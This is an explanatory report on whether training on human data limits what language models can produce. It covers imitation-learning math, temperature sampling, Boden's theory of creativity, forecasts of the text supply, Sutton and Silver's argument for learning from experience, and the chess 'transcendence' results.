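# Does Human Creativity Limit What Trained AI Models Can Produce? Imitation, Experience and the Evidence for a Ceiling

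## What does it mean to say that human data limits AI?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which developers train mainly on human writing, including web pages, books, scientific papers and software. Many people have concluded that a model's output can therefore be no better, or no more original, than that writing. Others, including the computer scientists Richard Sutton and David Silver, hold that systems get past this limit once they learn from the results of their own actions. A ceiling, in this report, is a claimed upper limit on the quality or novelty of a model's output. Much of the dispute persists because people have different ceilings in mind, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

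### How developers make a language model

Developers cut the training text into tokens, short pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token the author actually wrote slightly more probable. Pretraining consists of trillions of these adjustments and produces a base model. Next-token prediction is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce what people wrote or did in a given situation.

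The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact appeared, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and very large for a confident wrong one. Over a whole dataset, where p stands for the frequencies in the data and q for the model's probabilities, the average loss is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

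This sum equals the entropy of p, which no model can change, plus a gap between p and q, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the data exactly.

Suppose that in some chess position 60% of the players in the data make a strong move and 40% blunder. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the two moves has a loss of 0.67. A model that assigns 0.9 to the strong move and 0.1 to the blunder would play better chess, but its loss is 0.98. A model that is certain of the strong move has an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to a blunder that appears in the data. The loss depends on how well the model predicts the players' moves, not on how good those moves are, so a model that minimizes it blunders as often as the players do.

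*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version, in which several experts supply the data and the model with the lowest loss is the plain average of their distributions. This holds for an ideal learner with unlimited data and the capacity to fit any pattern. Real models have to guess at situations that never occurred in training (few chess games in any database are still identical beyond about move 15), so they may be worse than the average of their sources, or just different from it.

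To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called the temperature, T, changes the probabilities used in the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At a temperature of 1, the chess model above blunders 40% of the time. At 0.5 it blunders about 31% of the time, and at 0.1 less than 2%. The model, its training and its loss are the same in each case, which is one reason to be careful with arguments that go straight from "the model imitates people" to "the model can only equal them".

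Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, an evaluator scores each attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The evaluator might be the rules of a game, a proof checker, a human rater or another model. *AI in 2030*, a forecast by the research organisation Epoch AI, described two common arrangements. In software engineering, tests can easily check a solution even when it was hard to write. Where no reliable check exists, an existing language model may act as judge. Tests give no credit for resemblance to human work, but a judge model may well do so, since its standards come largely from human text.

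### Four ceilings

Someone who calls AI "capped by human data" may mean any of the following:

1. A model's output is no better than the work of the average contributor to its training data.
2. A model's output is no better than the work of the best contributor.
3. A model produces nothing beyond what people collectively know.
4. A model produces nothing better than human judges can recognise.

The average-contributor ceiling follows almost directly from the training loss. If a model matches the mixture of its sources and is sampled at a temperature of 1, its expected score on a task is the mean of its contributors' scores. A model that scored above that mean, on the same task and under the same scoring, would refute the claim. The mean also depends on how developers filter their text, because it covers only the contributors whose writing passes the filter. *Pretraining progress is mostly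 data*, a small-scale comparison of datasets and model designs since 2019, gives a sense of how far the mean can move. OpenWebText, its 2019 dataset, held about 9 billion tokens from pages linked in Reddit posts with enough upvotes. By 2025, open datasets drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

Most people seem to have the best-contributor ceiling in mind. Zhang and colleagues called it natural to assume that a model can at best match an expert, then proved that this assumption fails under some conditions. They use the term "transcendence" for a model scoring higher than every individual whose data it was trained on. To observe this, researchers need to know who the contributors were and how good each one was, and nobody knows either for web text. Chess is more convenient because players have ratings, so an experimenter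 can leave out every game by anyone above a chosen level.

The definition compares averages over a whole test, so it is easier to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose a cardiologist and a tax lawyer each score 90% in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an exam with equal parts medicine and tax, both get 60%. A model that learned from them and scores 85% in each field beats both overall, even though it scores lower than the cardiologist in medicine and lower than the lawyer in tax. Transcendence therefore refutes the claim that a model cannot have a higher average score than everyone it learned from. It leaves open whether a model can beat the best person on each question, which is a stronger requirement.

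Refuting the collective-knowledge ceiling requires a correct result that no person had reached before, verified independently of the model. Novelty is hard to confirm because no one has read everything, and a result that looks new may already appear in an obscure paper in the training data. Knowledge also has to mean what somebody has actually worked out. If it included everything that follows from what people know, every theorem would have been known as soon as someone wrote down the axioms, and the ceiling would be untestable.

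The human-judgement ceiling depends on the people who evaluate the work rather than those who contributed the data. People can often recognise better work than they can produce. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave the example of Harold Cohen, who wrote a picture-making program called AARON. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one, and said he would not have had the courage to use some of its colour schemes.

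An output would refute this ceiling if competent judges rated it poorly and a measurement independent of opinion later showed it to be superior. Boden's examples of misjudged human work suggest where such measurements are available. Ignaz Semmelweis's contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever, an infection that killed women after childbirth, by washing their hands. Counts of deaths can settle whether he was right, whatever the profession thinks. Vincent van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime, and only the opinions of later judges corrected that assessment. The claim can therefore be tested in medicine, engineering and games, but it is hard to say what observation would refute it in painting.

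A model that learns from human ratings could also be limited by when those ratings are made. Judges score an idea before anyone has seen its consequences, so they may dismiss one that they would admire once it had worked.

Some of these four claims can be false while others are true. A chess model may outplay everyone in its data with moves that stronger players have known for a century. That would refute the best-contributor ceiling, but the model would not have exceeded collective knowledge. A new theorem with a proof that mathematicians can follow goes beyond collective knowledge, but not beyond human judgement.

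### New and valuable

So far "better" has mostly meant a higher score, but the complaint is also about originality. Boden defined creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas, including theories, jokes, paintings and jet engines. Her later essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), added that the ideas should be surprising. An idea may be new only to the person who has it, or new in history as far as anyone knows. Only historical novelty bears on the collective-knowledge ceiling. Boden's example of a computer achieving it is a program that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip in the early 1980s. The design earned a patent, and patent law requires that an invention not be obvious to a person skilled in the field.

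Boden separated creativity into three kinds.

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a small solar system.
- Exploratory creativity works within a "conceptual space", a style of thought with its own mostly unspoken rules, and finds things there that nobody had noticed. A composer who writes a new fugue is doing this.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that ideas become possible which were not possible before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were basically strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, and with that opened up the whole field of aromatic chemistry.

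The border between exploration and transformation is not sharp. Any change of rule, however small, permits something the old rules excluded, but Boden preferred to count minor tweaks as exploration. Some theorists go further and argue that transformation is itself exploration of a space of possible rules. Boden replied that transformation, unlike exploration, changes at least one of the starting rules. But if these theorists are right, a program that can search for solutions might also search for rules, and there would be no barrier in principle between the two.

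On Boden's account, the common complaint that language models "only recombine" what people have written is weaker than it sounds. She credited Shakespeare's poetic images to combination, and she thought the vast majority of historically new work by professional artists and scientists was exploratory, and that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring. A model incapable of transformation could therefore still engage in most kinds of human creative practice.

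In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers. Programs could easily produce new pairings, but to keep the interesting ones they needed something like an adult's store of associations. One of the best systems of the day, the joke generator JAPE, had a network of some 30,000 items and produced riddles such as one about a depressed train (a "low-comotive"). Pretraining on trillions of words has since given models a vastly larger stock of associations, but this does not by itself enable them to judge which combinations are worth keeping. Boden noted that programs that evolved images by randomly changing their own rules still relied on a person to pick the best of each generation, because nobody could state aesthetic values clearly enough for a computer to apply them. In drug design, chemists could often state their criteria clearly enough.

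### The supply of text

Reports that AI is "running out of data" are about how much human text exists and how long it will last. They concern the pace of progress, which is a separate question from whether there is a ceiling. If the stock of web text doubled with more of the same, a model would still be matching the same distribution, only more closely. A model that had used up every public document might still be above or below any of the four ceilings.

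The best-known forecasts are Epoch AI's. In 2022, its paper *Will we run out of ML data?* concluded that datasets were growing so much faster than the stock of text that they would exhaust it if trends continued, with high-quality text running out in 2024. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens (90% confidence interval, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and would be fully used by about 2028 (80% interval, 2026 to 2032). Two findings had changed the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages trained models at least as well as curated books and papers, which multiplied the stock of good text by five, and models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied it by a further two to five.

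The date also depends on how developers spend their computing power. Many train smaller models on more text than is optimal for training alone, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if developers exceeded the optimum by a factor of five, the stock would last until 2027, and that a factor of 100 would have exhausted it by 2025. (For Llama 3-70B, a model from Meta, the factor was ten.)

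The latest revision, *AI in 2030* (September 2025), kept the stock at between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens and found that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. Epoch AI estimated that training sets were growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, while *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (2025) reported an estimate that usable internet text grows by less than 10% a year.

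People are also writing a shrinking share of new web text. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) ran a detector over almost half a million English-language pages and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of those in its July 2026 sample. The share was over a third among pages in that sample that had appeared since ChatGPT's release. Detectors make mistakes, but this one flagged only about 1% of .com pages in samples from before ChatGPT, so error cannot account for much of the rise.

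None of these forecasts implies that progress stops when the text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could keep enlarging models on a fixed dataset, with gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power, before reaching a plateau. Epoch AI suggested that images, audio and video might expand the stock of public data tenfold or more, if they prove as useful as text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argued that in a much faster scenario, where advances in AI speed up further advances, data shortages would slow the acceleration but not prevent it.

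The remaining source is text that models generate themselves, which raises the question of quality as well as supply. Epoch AI cited an estimate that, for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers had yielded trillions of tokens of generated training data, at least ten thousand for each human one. Epoch AI also raised the worry that a model can only generate what its learned distribution already contains, and that some important abilities may lie outside it. It replied that generated data can draw on more than the model. When a program runs and fails its tests, the failure provides information that was not in the training text.

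## Why do Sutton and Silver want AI to learn from experience?

Sutton and Silver think AI systems should get most of their knowledge from experience, by which Sutton means the stream of an agent's own actions, observations and rewards rather than records of what people did. A small example is a model that writes a program, runs it and learns from the tests it fails.

Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. Silver, his former student, led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. They make their case in four texts. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) draws a conclusion from seventy years of AI research. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025) discusses the limits of language models. Sutton then defended his views in two long interviews. The first was Patel's *Richard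 Sutton* (September 2025), with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the second, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he appeared with Javed, another former student, with whom he had just founded a company. Sutton claimed more when he spoke to Patel than he and Silver had in their paper a few months earlier, and the difference matters for judging the replies.

### The bitter lesson

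The essay claims that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as though the computing power they have today is all they will ever have. On that assumption, adding their own knowledge of chess or speech is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation has been getting exponentially cheaper for decades, so a method that can use more of it soon overtakes one that cannot.

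The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems with hand-coded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did much more computation. Sutton saw no necessary conflict between building in human knowledge and using more computation. But he argued that in practice the two compete for researchers' time, researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

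Language models partly fit this lesson, since nobody wrote the rules of grammar into them and their developers improved them for years largely by adding computation. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example: positive because they gave developers a way to use enormous amounts of computation, and negative because they depend on a finite stock of human writing, which eventually holds them back. He had told Patel that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more case of the lesson.

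That is a forecast, and the history in the essay only partly supports it. In most of the essay's examples, the losing side had coded its knowledge by hand. A language model instead learns human knowledge from data, and learning is one of the two methods the essay recommends. The essay even counts among the successes speech systems that learned from huge sets of recordings of people.

### The argument in steps

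Taken together, the four texts contain an argument with six premises:

1. Imitation gives a system no goal, and without a goal nothing makes one output right and another wrong.
2. A model of what people say is not a model of what will happen.
3. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are absent from existing data.
4. A model whose weights (its parameters) stay fixed after training cannot learn on the job.
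5. The world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so nobody can teach a system everything in advance.
6. In practice, starting from human knowledge has always held researchers back.

In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton grant that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that imitation alone can reach superhuman ability in many important fields. This claim concerns the collective-knowledge ceiling and, where people rate the outputs, the human-judgement ceiling. In the interview with Patel, Sutton went further and said that imitation is the wrong starting point, even for a system that will later learn from experience.

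### Goals and right answers

Sutton likes the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In reinforcement learning, the right action is whatever brings reward, so an agent can act, observe the reward and correct itself. A language model in conversation gets no such signal. Sutton concluded that imitation cannot even provide a "prior", a set of reasonable first guesses for later training to improve. He told Patel that a prior has to be a guess about something, and that there is nothing to guess about if nothing counts as the right thing to say.

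Patel answered that the model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. He described imitation as very short-horizon RL, in which the model guesses a token, sees the actual one and adjusts, like a child trying to say a word. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, published on his own site in October 2025, he treated each token as a complete episode, with a reward that depends on how well the model predicted it. In the interview, Sutton had already argued that next-token prediction is not a goal about the world, because predicting tokens does not influence them.

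Patel is right that pretraining has a standard, but it measures how closely the model matches human text. The chess model in the previous section minimised its loss by matching the players' moves, including their blunders. The model's guess also doesn't affect what it sees next in pretraining, since the next token is whatever the author wrote. So the comparison with RL leaves out the part Sutton cares about, which is finding out what one's own actions lead to.

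Patel's other reply is stronger. He argued that even if imitation has no goal, what a model learns from it may be useful once somebody supplies one. By the time of the interview, language models trained with RL had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel asked why the same approach could not extend to other fields. In the October piece he added that nobody could have trained a model to do this by RL from scratch. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He therefore seems to concede the point about priors, at least in mathematics, because a first guess at a proof becomes a guess about something once there is a way to check it. The premise that a model has no goal is true of base models, but not of models that have since trained against a score.

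In June 2026 Sutton also argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs, so it cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. On this view, discovery requires variation, evaluation and selection. Boden noticed the same gap in programs that evolved images and needed a person to pick the good ones. But the evaluation can happen outside the model. A language model and a proof checker can together vary, evaluate and select proofs, even if the model cannot do all three alone.

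### Predicting people and predicting the world

Patel suggested that a system must build a model of the world to predict trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton replied that language models are "mimicking things that have a model of the world", meaning people, and that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel pointed out that a model can predict how a user might respond if asked. Sutton said this is not a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model will not be surprised if its answer turns out wrong, and will not change.

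This part of Sutton's case looks overstated. A lot of text records events, and a model can't predict the next line of a ship's log or a laboratory notebook well without predicting the weather or the result of the experiment. Transcripts of conversations contain both sides, so pretraining also covers how people respond to what others say. The objection is still right in two respects. Written records cover the actions that people chose to take and thought worth writing down, so they may be little help in predicting the result of an action that nobody has tried. A deployed model also doesn't adjust its weights when it predicts wrongly, but that is because developers keep the weights frozen, and it would be equally true of a frozen model trained on anything else.

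The success of language models in mathematics did not change Sutton's view, because he thinks mathematics is a special case. He told Patel that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is more like standard planning, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he extended this argument to games. A Go program can compute the position that a move leads to, and the proof-checking language Lean determines what each step of a proof achieves. He said the hard part is to learn a model of an unfamiliar world and then plan with it, and he claimed that the field had no example of this.

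He added that there might be a counterexample, and MuZero is one. This DeepMind program, which Silver worked on, learned a model of its games and used it to plan. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that the system has discovered for itself. As examples of abstractions, he gave the odd private vocabularies that elite athletes develop for their own movements. The narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test, since people may disagree about what counts as a self-discovered abstraction.

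The exception for known rules limits what either side can infer from current results. If Sutton is right about it, gold medals in mathematics are weak evidence that the same training will work in medicine or management, where no program can compute an action's consequences. Software falls in between, because a computer can run a program and record exactly what it did, but can't compute whether customers will like it.

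### Discoveries that are not in the data

Silver and Sutton argue that existing human data cannot contain new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people currently understand. A system that learned to reason from human thought and expert answers might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits if its data were 5,000 years old, God if they were 1,000 years old, and Newtonian mechanics if they were 300 years old. People moved beyond each of these explanations by making hypotheses, running experiments and updating their principles. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that doesn't test its ideas against reality in this way becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however sophisticated it is.

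A discovery nobody has made is by definition not written down. Whether a system could work it out from existing writing probably depends on the field. Many theorems that no one has proved already follow from the axioms of arithmetic, so finding one takes search and checking but no new observation. A physicist with only the data of 1700 could not have found quantum mechanics by thinking harder, because nobody had done the relevant experiments. In cases between these two, the observations exist in separate papers but nobody has put them together.

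The paper's example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. This is good evidence that imitation plus a checker achieves more than imitation alone, but weaker evidence for the value of the richer experience that Silver and Sutton have in mind, with sensors, laboratories and years of continuous learning.

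### Learning on the job

After the September interview, Patel summarized Sutton as arguing that language models cannot learn on the job, so AI will need a new architecture for continual learning however far developers scale them. With that architecture, Patel said, a separate training phase would be unnecessary. Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because until recently nobody would have thought of learning as anything else. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he found it strange that anyone claims PhD-level expertise for a system that has stopped learning.

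The usual answer is that models learn within their context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. If a user explains how a company files its invoices, the model can follow the procedure for the rest of the conversation. Patel gave the example of a model that notices its approach to a mathematics problem is wrong and tries another. Javed responded that context changes only the model's state. The model already learned during training how to act in different states, and the context adds nothing to what it learned. For contrast, he described people who lose proprioception, the sense of how the body is positioned. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing a method that had worked for decades.

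Sutton accepts adaptation in context more readily in his paper with Silver than he does in interviews. In a footnote, they say that adaptation may happen by any means, and list both updating weights and adapting in context based on feedback. By that definition, a language model agent that tries something, sees an error message and tries something else is learning from experience, if only until the conversation ends. The remaining disagreement is about how much a system can learn this way and how long the learning lasts.

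Developers can also choose to keep updating a model's weights after release, and some do. Sequoia's Sonya Huang gave the example of Cursor, a coding tool whose maker updates its autocomplete model with data from users. Javed agreed that this is continual learning but called it inefficient. The company pools data from thousands or millions of people, so no single user can teach the model something specific to their own work.

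The pooling gets around a technical problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If a network adjusts all its weights in response to one new example, it damages what it knew before. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and proposes two changes to the way networks learn:

- Every weight gets its own step size, which determines how far one example can move it, and the network learns these step sizes along with everything else. Most weights would move very little, so new examples would not destroy old knowledge.
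- The network keeps adding new units with random initial weights. Ordinary training uses random weights only at the start, and over time that variety runs out. Sutton and colleagues published an algorithm that replenishes it, continual backprop, in the journal *Nature*.

Javed does not think developers could apply these methods to an existing language model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. He would train a new foundation model with the new algorithms. This is an objection to how current networks are built, and it does not settle whether the new network should begin with human text.

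### The big world and synthetic data

The most distinctive premise is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, which Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. Part of the reason is that the world contains other agents. Two equally complex systems cannot fully model each other, so even the largest system in existence would have to rely on approximations if there were a second one like it. No agent can be optimal everywhere, and the best it can do is keep adjusting its approximations to the part of the world it is in. Patel gave the example of a new employee, who becomes useful by learning how the company works and what its clients prefer. Sutton took this as support for the hypothesis, because nobody could have put all of that into a training set beforehand.

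The hypothesis also explains why Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". A program that generates data is small, so the world it describes is small too and will leave out friction, wear and what other people are thinking. Javed objects that somebody has to decide which synthetic data are good. A developer building a drone that navigates by echolocation would first have to hire experts to work out what the training data should look like, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need those experts. When Huang suggested that the model's own loss could show which datasets help, Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday.

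Huang offered self-driving cars as a counterexample, since several newer companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust for real roads. Javed replied that building such a simulator takes a large team, and that the same people must then find and fix the places where it departs from reality. He accepts simulation, but wants agents to build their own simulators from experience so that they can correct the simulators without waiting for an engineer.

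This bottleneck is tightest where experts must design each synthetic dataset, and much looser where a model generates attempts and an automatic check keeps the correct ones. People still write the problems and choose the check, but the estimate for DeepSeek R1 suggests that their share of the resulting data can be tiny. The question about engineers on holiday also concerns current practice. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that automating AI research is now a major focus at the leading companies. If they succeed, designing datasets might no longer require people, though Sutton's complaint that a simulated world is too small would still apply.

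### What they propose instead

Silver and Sutton describe agents that learn from a stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot typically carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next. These agents act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as dialogue. Their rewards come from measured consequences rather than an expert's judgment beforehand, and they plan with a model of the world that they keep correcting from experience. A health assistant connected to wearable devices might predict how a user's sleep and heart rate would change if it recommended a gym or a podcast, and revise its model when the prediction was wrong. The user would still set the goal. The system might turn "improve my fitness" into a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and steps, and would adjust the combination if the user was unhappy with the results.

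Long-term goals create an obvious difficulty, because a reward that arrives after ten years gives little guidance on what to do today. Sutton's solution is temporal-difference learning, which he invented. The agent keeps a value function, V, which estimates how much reward lies ahead of it in a given situation. After each step it computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is any reward just received, s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 50%, captures a piece and revises the estimate to 65%. There is no reward yet, so with γ at 1 the value of δ is 0.15, and this rise immediately reinforces the capture. Someone building a company gets a similar signal from any sign that it is more likely to succeed.

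Patel doubted that a reward signal could carry all the detail a person absorbs in a new job. Sutton replied that reward is only a small part of what an agent learns from, because everything it senses helps train its model of how one event leads to another.

The proposal has weaknesses that Sutton and Silver largely admit. Sutton told Patel that no current method is good at carrying over what an agent learns in one situation to others, and that when networks do generalise well, it is because researchers tinkered with them until they did. In their paper, Sutton and Silver acknowledge that earlier RL agents mastered simulated tasks with precise rewards but not open-ended problems, and that human data gave AI its breadth. They also note that gaining experience in the physical world takes time, since drug trials, for example, cannot be completed overnight.

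This last point is hard to reconcile with the bitter lesson. Self-play in Go scales with computation because a computer can play millions of games a day. But an agent can gain experience of patients, factories or the climate only as fast as events happen, and more processors will not make that much faster. An agent could practise in a simulator, but Sutton and Javed reject simulators made by people. Learning from experience therefore depends heavily on whether an agent can learn a good enough model of its own from limited experience, an ability that Sutton says the field lacks.

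### Limited, or the wrong place to start?

Most of the premises support only the claim that imitation alone is limited. If discoveries are missing from the data, frozen models cannot adapt and the world is too big to teach in advance, then a system needs another source of knowledge after it has learned from people, but these premises give no reason to skip learning from people. Patel accepted during the interview that AI with human-like or animal-like abilities will need continual learning, whether or not it starts from a language model.

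The stronger conclusion rests on the argument about goals and on the historical record. The argument about goals is much weaker once developers add a score. On the historical record, Sutton told Patel that starting with human knowledge need not be bad, but that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He suggested that people get locked into the approach psychologically, but described this explanation as speculation. By 2026 he sounded milder, saying in the Sequoia Capital interview that prior knowledge and learning should be friends, and that he emphasised learning mainly because everyone else was neglecting it.

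Sutton's best case is AlphaZero, which learned without human games and beat AlphaGo, which had used them. Patel observed that AlphaGo was already superhuman, so learning from human games had not stopped it from surpassing human players. Sutton also sets aside the success of language models in mathematics because the rules are known. But the rules of Go are known too, and a program can easily play a huge number of games. If known rules make mathematics a poor guide to the rest of the world, the same is true of AlphaZero.

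Sutton also argued that infants wave their arms and move their eyes without any example to copy, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Even when a teacher says that the capital of France is Paris, nobody shows the pupil which muscles to move to say it. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and process the meat safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning.

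Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, raised a different objection in October 2025, which was that animals do not start from nothing either. A newborn zebra is soon up and running. It could hardly have learned that so quickly by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, and Karpathy sees pretraining as their crude substitute for it. He seems right that learning from experience usually builds on something, which weakens the use of squirrels as evidence for starting with an empty network, but this does not show that human text is the best thing to build on. Sutton would prefer to start from another machine. Once one agent has learned about the world, people can copy it and let the copy continue learning. That would avoid a great deal of repeated learning, though the first agent would still need some other starting point.

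In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton wrote that the era of experience would combine the self-discovery of AlphaZero with the generality of systems trained on human data, and that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. They did not call for starting with an untrained network. The case that imitation alone is limited is fairly strong, but the argument that it is the wrong starting point assumes that a pattern in the history of AI will continue.

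### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Silver have both since founded companies to pursue the idea. Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, another reinforcement learning company. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn in real time without storing or replaying data, and that its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Javed acknowledged in the Sequoia Capital interview that such an agent is impossible with current memory technology, and estimated that it is five to ten years away. He also expects results to get worse before they get better, so he thinks laboratories with products to sell will not try this approach.

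The name comes from a design that Sutton presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent in which every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions by setting itself subtasks. Sutton and Javed hope to have continual deep learning, an early step in the research plan, working in the next couple of years.

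Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is far larger. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm. Its stated mission is to create a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, write as investors that it will use no pretraining, which commits the company to the view that imitation is the wrong starting point. Oak Lab is less strict about pretraining. Javed said developers can do as much of it as they want, provided the model goes on learning afterwards. He also holds that no single system could learn everything, which seems to conflict with Ineffable's mission if "all" is meant literally.

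Neither company appears to have announced a research result by early September 2026. Kahn reported that Ineffable had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder, four of them Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind, and that it confirmed the hires but declined to comment further. Coverage of Oak Lab's launch described its aims and its founders' earlier work. If either company built an agent that became broadly competent without human text, that would be the first direct evidence for the stronger claim outside games and simulations.

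## Can a model that only imitates people outperform them?

Imitation learning does not generally aim to produce a student better than its teacher, as the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes. But "the expert" in the survey's definition can be any number of people, and a model that learned from many people can sometimes outperform each of them. Zhang and colleagues worked out the simplest way this can happen and tested it on chess.

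### Why ordinary sampling never beats the best expert

Suppose that k experts supply the data, and that each of them is equally likely to have answered any given question. The ideal imitator then gives every answer the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected score, R, is the sum over all possible answers of the answer's probability times its reward, so averaging the probabilities averages the scores too:

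R(model) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] / k ≤ R(best expert)

An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it. At a temperature of 1, the model therefore ties with the best expert if all the experts are equally good, and otherwise does worse.

This theorem doesn't cover lower temperatures, however, and it assumes that experts write equally often about what they know and what they don't. If the temperature is lower or the assumption is false, the model may outperform every expert.

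### Low temperature as a vote

Three chess players face the same position. Each plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular blunder, different for each player. A model that imitates all three equally gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2. If the best move scores 1 and a blunder scores 0, the model averages 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the same as each player. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampling program squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives the best move a probability of 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04) ≈ 0.57. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always plays its most probable move, which here is the best one, so its average score approaches 1.

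| Temperature | Score with three different blunders | Score with one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.02 |
| Approaching 0 (top choice only) | 1 | 0 |

If all three players share one blunder, the model gives it a probability of 0.6, and lowering the temperature raises that probability until the model blunders every time. The same would happen to a model trained on only one of the players. So the improvement depends on both mixing the players and lowering the temperature. When the players' blunders differ, mixing makes each one less likely, and the low temperature then removes them.

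Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts, although the best move needs only more votes than any other single move. They proved that a model beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if its top choices score higher on average than the best expert.

The figures above use the standard temperature rule, with weights of p to the power 1/T. The paper defines its softmax, the function that produces the new probabilities, with weights of exp(p/T). With only the four moves in the example, the paper's rule would give the best move a probability of 0.33 at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 1 it would give 0.29, while the standard rule leaves the probability at 0.40. The two rules agree as the temperature approaches zero, and the proofs rely only on that limit. In the chess experiment, a temperature of 1 leaves the original distribution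 unchanged, as under the standard rule.

A model can outperform the people it imitates even if it learns from only one expert, provided that expert's errors are random. For example, a player might move at random 90% of the time and otherwise play the best move. In a position with 30 legal moves, this player would choose the best one 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. A model of this player would play perfectly at a temperature near zero, because it would almost always choose the most likely move. However, real players also make habitual mistakes, which a low temperature preserves.

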